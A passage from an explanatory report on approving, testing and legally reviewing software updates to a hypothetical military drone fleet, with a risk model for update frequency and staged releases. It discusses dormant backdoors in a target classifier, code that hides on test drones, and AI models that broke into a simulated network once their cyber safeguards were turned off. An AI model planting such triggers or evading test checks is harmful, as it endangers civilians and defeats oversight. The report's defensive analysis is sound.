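An update may expose a drone to hackers without changing what it hits, as with a new radio library, or change what it hits without giving hackers a new way in, as with a new perception model. An official who approves one aspect of an update therefore can't assume that the others are acceptable.

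### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. According to the text in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), designers must match cybersecurity and tamper protection to the harm that an intruder or an unintended strike could cause. The relevant staff must also be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources, which is hard to do for a neural network because people can't tell how it works by reading its weights.

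Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve each strike. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a Pentagon statement that the directive keeps a human operator in the loop, which goes further than the directive's wording.

After a weapon's first operational tests, every change must go through appropriate testing to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools where they can, and must look for new operating states. The Pentagon's test office can order extra tests of each new state. If an update changes how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need another operational test.

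Suppose a drone in the hypothetical fleet has five states: searching, tracking, waiting for approval, diving and returning. The designers allow eight of the 20 possible transitions between them. Retraining the model on striped trucks doesn't change these. An update that lets the drone go straight from tracking to diving adds a ninth, which allows it to strike without the operator's approval. That update might take only one line of code, but it would justify testing the whole system again.

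It would also turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous weapon. Most autonomous weapons need a senior review by three top Pentagon officials before formal development and another before fielding, in addition to the approvals in the table. Exceptions include supervised weapons that defend a base by shooting at incoming missiles. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval.

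Little is publicly known about how senior reviews work in practice. In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes an official who said the process had since started but the details were classified. Nobody has published how long a senior review takes, so outsiders can't tell whether it would delay an urgent update by days or months.

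The directive also requires the senior officials to verify, before fielding, that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

### The version ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* was still discussing what it should contain in the week of the deadline. No new version had become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without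 publishing it.

The memorandum does indicate what the update should contain, because the update has to fit a policy that calls for both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing and validation. The policy also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. In the hypothetical fleet, this would prevent a supplier from sending a new perception model straight to the drones.

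A Just Security article also calls for clearer definitions. In its example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. An update that adds this ability needs no senior review if they still count as semi-autonomous, but probably does if they don't.

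In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review, but the directive's waiver clause doesn't cover its testing rules. Under AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and give the reasons and duration. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee voted in June for broader rules that stress human judgment but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Rules in a statute would be harder to remove than those in a directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite.

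### Faster cybersecurity approval

An ordinary authorization to operate usually expires after a set period, and the system's owner must then reapply. That schedule suits an office network better than a drone that gets new software every week. The Department of Defense (2022) therefore created continuous authorization, which has no expiry date. The owner must continuously monitor the system's security controls, defend it against attacks in real time, and build its software by an approved method. The authorization remains valid only while the measured risk stays acceptable.

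Continuous authorization changes only how an owner renews permission, so a new system still needs an ordinary authorization first. It also depends on a steady flow of data. The fleet's build server is always connected and can report its condition every minute, but a drone stored in a crate near the front may report nothing for three weeks. The official could reasonably rely on continuous monitoring for the server and ask for an attestation report from each drone before launch.

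In September 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced a wider scheme, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (Department of War, 2025). Its five phases are design, build, test, onboard and operations, according to ExecutiveGov. Its ten principles include automation, continuous monitoring and cyber survivability. A separate scheme, Software Fast Track, aims to speed up approval of outside software by asking suppliers for standard security evidence.

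These reforms may not address the longest delay. *Outpaced*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than a decade of attempts to speed up military software approval. It concluded that the first half of the process takes the most time for new software and remains "almost entirely unaddressed". For an already authorized fleet, this delay matters less for the weekly model update than for a new supplier's navigation module.

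### The push for speed in 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. He listed authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate.

Hegseth also told the department to arrange with AI companies to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. This target applies to commercial products such as large language models, not to the fleet's truck detector, which has no public release. But if developers built the fleet's mission planner on a commercial model, testing, security approval and installation of each new version would all have to fit within those 30 days.

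The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that Congress hasn't imposed by law. Much of Directive 3000.09 seems to fit that description, as do the Army's own rules on legal review. Hegseth didn't specify whether the board could waive the directive's testing rules, and there is no public case of it doing so. The board can't waive the law of war, because those obligations don't come from Pentagon policy.

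Guidance issued later in the year kept more of the usual checks. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, sets procedures for modernising and reusing software. According to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026), the instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" that must pass the same reviews and security tests as hand-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to security or safety. Developers must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.

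Under these rules, an AI system could write a fix for the fleet's weapon-release logic, but a person would have to approve it. A careful reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour needs ten hours to read a 2,000-line change, however quickly the AI wrote it. Automated scans, like those the Army now runs on new battlefield applications, can help the reviewer find flaws but don't replace the approval.

### When does a changed classifier become a new weapon?

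Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its practice of legal review predates it, and Pentagon policy requires a review of every new or modified weapon. Two Army lawyers writing for the Lieber Institute explain that reviewers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. Reviewers may also recommend limits on the weapon's use or extra training.

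Under the Army's more specific rules, the original legal opinion on a weapon becomes invalid if soldiers modify it in a way that substantially changes the weapon's intended use or expected effects. A central office then has to review the weapon again. The lawyers call this office a "single point of failure" that can't keep up with changes at the front.

In their scenario, tanks are disguised with tyres, and retraining the classifier, the part of the model that identifies objects, would let the weapons find the same tanks as before. The intended use hasn't changed, which is a good argument against a new legal review.

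The weapon's effects may have changed, though. Suppose the reviewed model mistook two in every 1,000 civilian vehicles for tanks, and the retrained one mistakes 12 because it often misidentifies farm trailers carrying old tyres. The weapon's purpose and target list are the same, but it now endangers six times as many civilian vehicles. A lawyer who approved it based on the old figure would have good reason to review it again.

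The developers therefore need to measure the rate of this error to tell whether the update needs a review. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below two in 1,000, they would have to test the model on about 1,500 civilian vehicles without a mistake, since 0.998^1500 ≈ 0.05. If crews need the update within hours, the test pictures must already exist. The pictures should also resemble what the weapon will encounter, so some should show civilian vehicles carrying tyres.

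CSIS argues that software that selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Lawyers could then no longer treat a new classifier as a minor change to a drone, but they would still have to decide which changes were large enough to require a new review.

British lawyers face the same difficulty under a stricter legal duty. Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires it to review new weapons. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the reviews at several stages of procurement. British policy since 2022 also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement appropriate to the context. A minister could change that policy but couldn't waive the treaty duty, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite much of the American system itself. But Article 36 doesn't define "new". The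 International Committee of the Red Cross advised in its 2006 guide that states should also review weapons modified after an earlier review, but it wasn't considering software retrained every week.

### Three ways to review changes

Lawyers could review every change, which would give them the best chance of noticing a small but dangerous one and would follow the literal wording of the Pentagon's rule on modified weapons. But if the fleet's developers finished an update every week and each review took two weeks, two reviews would always be under way and every update would reach the drones two weeks late. Lawyers who reviewed 52 similar updates a year might also start to approve them without much thought.

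Under a threshold, which is closer to the Army's approach, lawyers review only substantial changes. Most updates then go out quickly, but small changes can add up. Suppose a review is required only when an update raises the rate of mistakes about civilian vehicles by more than 0.1 percentage points. Ten updates that each add 0.05 points would raise the rate from 0.2 to 0.7 percent without any review. Developers can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version that lawyers reviewed instead of the previous version. The third update would then be 0.15 points worse and trigger a review.

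Lawyers could also approve a range of changes in advance. The Army lawyers suggest one overall review of a base system. Legal staff in the theatre of war would then check modifications to it. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get certain future changes approved in advance.

For the hypothetical fleet, the advance approval might allow any new perception model that meets four conditions:

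- it looks only for military trucks
- it mistakes no more than two in 1,000 civilian vehicles for them
- it keeps the required score at 80 percent or higher
- it comes with no change to the weapon-release logic

A legal adviser near the front could check the test results against this list in about an hour. Anything outside the range would go back for a full review.

This is the most practical method for a weapon that changes every week, but it relies heavily on the tests. A model with the white-ring backdoor could meet all four conditions. The approval should therefore expire after a few months, or sooner if crews report an unexpected kind of mistake. The adviser's promotion should also not depend on the commander who wants the update.

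### Four updates to the hypothetical fleet

The table shows one reasonable way to apply these rules. It isn't official policy.

| Update | Cybersecurity | Testing | Legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map correction | Covered by the existing authorization | Automated checks and simulated flights | None, unless it affects a protected site or the permitted area |
| Library patch | Scan the new version and update the component list | Bench tests of every function that uses the library | None if the drone behaves as before |
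| Retrained target classifier | Check the origin of the pictures and weights | Full perception tests, then flights | Local check against the advance approval |
| New target class | Same as for a retrained classifier | Realistic operational tests | Full review |

A map correction that moves a road by 80 metres could go out the same day. It still needs testing, because a small data file can do as much damage as new code. The faulty CrowdStrike update was one such file. If the correction moves the boundary of a hospital, a lawyer should review it before release.

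A library patch can be urgent if it fixes a flaw that the enemy could exploit, but it can also change what the drones report. Suppose a new version of the video library converts colours slightly differently, and the model's score for a typical truck falls from 82 percent to 78. If the required score is 80, the drones would stop reporting that truck. The testers should therefore rerun the perception tests even though the model itself hasn't changed.

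The striped-truck update retrains the classifier but keeps the same targets, so a local legal check should be enough if the results fall within the advance approval. If the drones are autonomous weapons, the update may also need a new senior review, because the directive lists expected enemy countermeasures among the changes that can require one, and striped paint is a countermeasure. The fleet's owner can avoid this by describing changes in enemy camouflage in the original request, so that the senior officials' approval covers stripes.

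A new target class needs the most scrutiny. Suppose commanders want the drones to attack fuel tankers as well as military trucks. Many tankers supply civilian filling stations, and a camera can't show where the fuel is going. Lawyers would have to consider where and when the drones could tell military tankers from civilian ones, and might limit the new class to roads that only the military uses. For an autonomous weapon, the change would probably also require a senior review before formal development and another before fielding.

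The signed description of each update should state which of these categories it belongs to, and someone other than its developer should confirm the category. Otherwise a developer in a hurry could label an update that adds a new target class as a retrained classifier.

### Does slow approval cost lives, or do skipped tests?

American officials often argue that delay is dangerous. After Hegseth issued a directive on defences against drones, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Until a weapon that shoots down drones is approved, the troops it should protect remain exposed. A later memo aimed to reform the long approval process for such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected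 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The Patriot failure of 1991, in which 28 soldiers died, shows that a late software update can be deadly. Faster approval alone wouldn't have saved them, because the Army had released the corrected software nine days before the attack. Nobody has published a count of deaths caused by waiting for a test or a legal review.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) made the opposite case in a letter to the Pentagon about the planned update of Directive 3000.09. He warned that foreign adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents, and that allies might respond by restricting American access to bases and airspace. He also asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops.

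Gallego's letter is an argument rather than evidence of an accident, but test results give it some support. The Pentagon's tests in fiscal year 2025 found that four systems were not survivable, which commanders might otherwise have learned from an enemy attack. There is no publicly documented case of an autonomous weapon killing the wrong people because of a fault that went undetected when a test was waived. However, secrecy makes such a case hard to find, and few of these weapons have been in service for long.

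Commanders can sometimes reduce the harm from waiting for an update without skipping any tests, as regular restarts would have done for the Patriot. If the fleet's current model has begun to confuse buses with trucks, the commander can require a person to approve every strike, or keep the drones away from bus routes, until the corrected model has passed its tests.

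## Is it safer to update often or seldom?

An update may introduce a fault or an attack, but waiting leaves known flaws open and gives the enemy time to adapt. The safest frequency depends mainly on how often updates are harmful and how quickly the enemy exploits flaws. Nobody has published either figure for a weapon, but a simple model can show how each one affects the safest frequency.

### A model of the trade-off

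Suppose the hypothetical fleet receives n evenly spaced updates a year, and each has a chance p of being harmful. Harmful updates then add np to the yearly risk. Suppose also that people find v serious flaws a year in the drones' software, and that the enemy has a chance r of exploiting an open flaw on any given day. Updates are 365/n days apart, so an average flaw waits half that time for its fix. The total is:

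yearly risk ≈ np + 365vr/(2n)

More updates increase the risk from bad updates and reduce the risk from open flaws. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at:

n = √(365vr/(2p))

With invented inputs of v = 10 and both r and p at 0.001, the best frequency is about 43 updates a year, or one every eight or nine days. If p is 0.01, also an invented value, the best frequency falls to about 14 a year, or one every 26 days.

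| Updates a year | Yearly risk if p = 0.001 | Yearly risk if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 43 | 0.085 | 0.47 |
| 365 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

These are expected numbers of incidents, so some exceed one. When the number is small, it is close to the chance of having at least one incident that year.

The owner doesn't need to find the exact minimum. With p at 0.001, any frequency from 30 to 60 updates a year keeps the risk within about 7 percent of the lowest value. Misjudging p can raise the risk much more. An owner who updates 43 times a year because p seems to be 0.001, when it is really 0.01, faces a risk of 0.47 instead of the 0.27 possible at the best frequency for that p.

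In this model, the risks are small and independent, a harmful update and an exploited flaw do equal harm, and each update fixes every flaw found since the last one. The assumption of equal harm is doubtful, because a bad update can reach the whole fleet, while an enemy exploiting a radio flaw may reach only the drones within range. If a bad update did ten times as much damage, the best frequency would fall from 43 to 14, just as if p were ten times higher.

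Fixes also take time to write and test. If that takes 20 days, every flaw stays open 20 days longer, however often the fleet updates. This adds 10 × 20 × 0.001 = 0.2 to the yearly risk, more than twice the 0.085 in the table. Halving the time needed for a fix would then help more than any change in update frequency.

The chance p may depend on n. A fixed team of testers has less time for each update when updates are more frequent. If p rose in proportion to n and reached 0.001 at 43 updates a year, the best frequency would be about 34 a year. But frequent updates can also be smaller, with less new code to go wrong.

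### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

Evidence on r comes from civilian computing, where attackers have become much faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attackers began using these flaws an average of a week before a fix came out (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). The figure was 63 days in 2018 and fell below zero in 2024 (Suzu Labs, *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change*, 2026). More frequent updates can't prevent an attack on a flaw that the developers don't know about, but they can shorten the attack once someone discovers it.

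However, most flaws are never exploited. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024 and seven in 2022. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited rose from less than 0.1 percent in 2022 to 0.8 percent in 2025.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* adds that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Officials may add a flaw to the list well after the first attack, so these positive numbers don't contradict Mandiant's negative one.

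If, based on these figures, each flaw has a 0.8 percent chance of being exploited, spread evenly over 28.5 days, r is very roughly 0.00028. With v = 10 and p = 0.001, the best frequency is then about 23 updates a year, or one every 16 days. But r could be much higher for a weapon, because a state that has taken apart a captured drone can concentrate on the few flaws that matter in it, while many civilian attackers look for flaws that let them into lots of companies at once.

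An update may also come too late, closing the flaw but leaving an intruder's code running. Kutscher reports that spies spent a median of 122 days in a network before anyone noticed. Some malware on network equipment survived restarts and the usual clean-up, and investigators had little to examine because these devices have little storage and can't run ordinary security tools. Many small drones have the same limitations.

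### AI systems that find and exploit flaws

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run without human help, although the designers had not planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

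*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months building the network.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The network was smaller than a typical company's and had no security team on duty, and a setup error gave the models access to internal resources the designers had meant to block. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the test doesn't show what an ordinary user could do. Zero Energy resembles a drone developer's office network more than a drone, but an intruder on that office network might be able to reach the build server.

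Another test is closer to what an enemy might do with a captured drone. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured how well models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the easy ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. Neither solved any in the hardest category, "Elite".

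Real attacks have changed more slowly. Kutscher doesn't attribute 2025's breaches directly to AI, so AI probably doesn't explain most of the fall to minus seven days. In September 2026, British officials still saw no increase in attacks to match the record number of fixes. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap open models and publicly available hacking tools to exploit familiar weaknesses. Leaving known flaws open is therefore more dangerous than it was a year ago, even if the enemy has no access to the best models.

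### Does AI speed up repair too?

AI speeds up finding flaws and writing fixes. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". AISI staff tried frontier models on a test copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems in two weeks.

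Defenders have had earlier or less restricted access to some AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* describes how AI companies gave software makers their strongest models before the public in spring 2026, so they could fix their products. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a later programme for approved defenders. In testing, its specialised model answered 95 percent of requests for advanced security work, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent.

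But a fix still has to reach the drone. Suppose the 20 days in the earlier example consist of ten days to write a fix and ten to test, approve and deliver it. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the total falls only to 11 days, because test flights and slow radio links take as long as before. The added risk then falls from 0.2 to 0.11. But if attackers' use of AI also triples r, the added risk is 10 × 11 × 0.003 = 0.33, which is higher than the 0.2 before either side had AI.

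Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. He argues that defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). For example, an attacker can let an AI system try a thousand things and keep whatever works, but a drone's owner can't let one rewrite the drone's software without checking the result.

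Large numbers of fixes also create work. In May 2026, the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a rush of updates and warned that some old systems might no longer be worth keeping if nobody could secure them, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Of a thousand Linux fixes, most would probably concern features that a drone doesn't use, so the developers should start with code that handles radio messages or camera images. They can't take too long, because the enemy can study a public fix to find the flaw. An AI system can compare the old and new code and help the enemy write an attack on drones that haven't been updated.

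### Harm from updating and from not updating

The best-known harmful update, the faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million computers on 19 July 2024, was an accident. The security company CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't help computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company had sent the file to all its customers at once, and later promised to release such files in stages.

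Ukraine's F-16s faced the opposite danger in March 2025, when Washington briefly withheld software support. Paulus writes that the jets risked becoming inoperable without American updates. The pause was too short to show how long they could have kept flying or how much less effective they would have become, but it does show a disadvantage of frequent updates that the model leaves out. A fleet designed for 43 updates a year would miss three or four in a month-long interruption, while one designed for two might miss none.

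A US Army case shows that units can be slow to install an update after its release. The Common Remotely Operated Weapons Station is a gun mount that soldiers control from inside a vehicle, so it isn't autonomous. The update, a maintenance aid with no security purpose, warns operators if they switch on the mount while its travel locks are engaged. According to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026), the Army planned to release it in February 2023 but did so in August 2024, and gave units 120 days to install it. By May 2025, units had reported completing the update on only about 37 percent of the mounts, and by July the figure was still under 50 percent.

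Mundane problems delayed the installation. The Army's tracking system didn't send reminders, and the Army may have lacked the money to ship the software discs and the people to install them. The officials who issued the instruction had no authority to enforce it and didn't monitor progress until GAO asked. GAO estimates that finishing the installation could save more than $130 million over the mount's remaining 30 years or so.

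For a security fix, such delays would undo much of the benefit of frequent releases. If each update reached a random half of the fleet, the average flaw would stay open on a drone for one and a half release intervals instead of half an interval. In practice, the same drones may miss every update. Army officials said that National Guard, Reserve and stored mounts see less use, so their units may not give the update priority. In the hypothetical fleet, the owner should count how many drones have installed an update, and follow up on the 35 that haven't reported back, before paying for more frequent releases.

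### Releasing an update in stages

In a staged release, the owner sends an update to a few drones, watches the results and then sends it to more. The hypothetical fleet might update 10 drones on Monday, another 100 on Wednesday and the remaining 890 on Friday. If the update stops drones from starting, the owner finds out on Monday and has 10 broken drones instead of 1,000.

The 10 test drones should represent the fleet. If ten units have each modified their drones, the owner should take one from each, because a fault may appear only with a particular radio or motor. The owner should also pick the drones at random each time and keep the choice secret. Otherwise, an attacker could write code that checks a drone's serial number and stays inactive on the test group.

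Testing an update on a small group of drones is likely to miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one flight in 100, ten test flights have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and a 95 percent chance takes about 300 flights. A small group of one-way drones can't reach that number on strike flights, because each drone can make only one.

A dormant backdoor is even harder to catch. The code hidden in SolarWinds' software stayed inactive for up to two weeks, so it would have passed a five-day release. The white-ring backdoor could stay inactive much longer, because all 10 test drones would work normally until the enemy painted the rings. By then the whole fleet would have the model.

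Waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. With v = 10 and r = 0.001, holding each update for a week adds 0.07 to the yearly risk. Suppose the wait catches 80 percent of harmful updates before they reach the main fleet.

| | Without staging | With a one-week wait |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.001, 43 updates a year | 0.085 | 0.12 |
| p = 0.01, 14 updates a year | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The wait reduces the total risk only when updates are fairly likely to be harmful. An owner with very reliable updates would do better with a shorter wait. If a one-day wait caught as many harmful updates as a one-week wait, the risk at p = 0.001 would fall to about 0.06. A day is long enough to find drones that won't start, which is the kind of fault that staging catches best.

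The owner can also match the wait to the urgency of the update. A fix for a flaw that the enemy is already exploiting might go to 10 drones for two hours and then to the rest. A non-urgent navigation module could stay with the test group for a month. For one-way drones that fly within days of delivery, it makes more sense to stage the release by factory batch, putting the new software on 10 of the next 1,000 drones.

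### Keeping part of the fleet on different software

An owner who runs different software on some of the drones can limit the damage if staging misses a dormant trigger. Suppose 500 drones use one supplier's software and 500 use another's, with independent risks. A harmful update then hits half the fleet instead of all of it. But there are twice as many updates, so the expected number of drones hit in a year stays the same.

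Using two suppliers lowers the chance of losing the whole fleet. If a supplier sends 43 updates a year and each has a 0.001 chance of being harmful, a fleet with one supplier has about a 4 percent chance each year of a harmful update that reaches every drone. With two suppliers, the chance that both send a harmful update in the same year is only about 0.2 percent. A commander who can fight with 500 drones but not with none would value this reduction highly.

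The two programs have to be truly different. Unrelated suppliers may use the same flawed library, as in CNA's example, or the same operating system, training dataset or build service. A flaw in the Linux kernel could affect all 1,000 drones even if each supplier wrote its own navigation and perception software.

A second program also requires another team of developers, another set of tests and approvals, and crews who know both versions. If this cost $5 million a year, it would add $5,000 per drone for a fleet of 1,000 but only $50 for a fleet of 100,000. Each program could also become less safe if the same number of testers had to check twice as many updates.

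A cheaper option is to keep 100 drones one version behind. This costs little extra, and those drones would still work if the newest update failed, but they would keep the flaws that the update fixed. They should therefore stay in reserve at the depot, away from enemy radio signals, until crews have used the new version for a few weeks. This reserve won't help if the trigger has been in the software for several versions.

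Separate signing keys and servers for each unit protect against an intruder who breaks into one channel, but this defence weakens as attacks get cheaper. In the earlier example, a $2 million attack on one unit could never pay for itself, because success saved the enemy only $470,000. If AI cut the cost to $47,000, the attack would be worth trying if its chance of success were above 10 percent, and the enemy could try the same methods on the other nine units.
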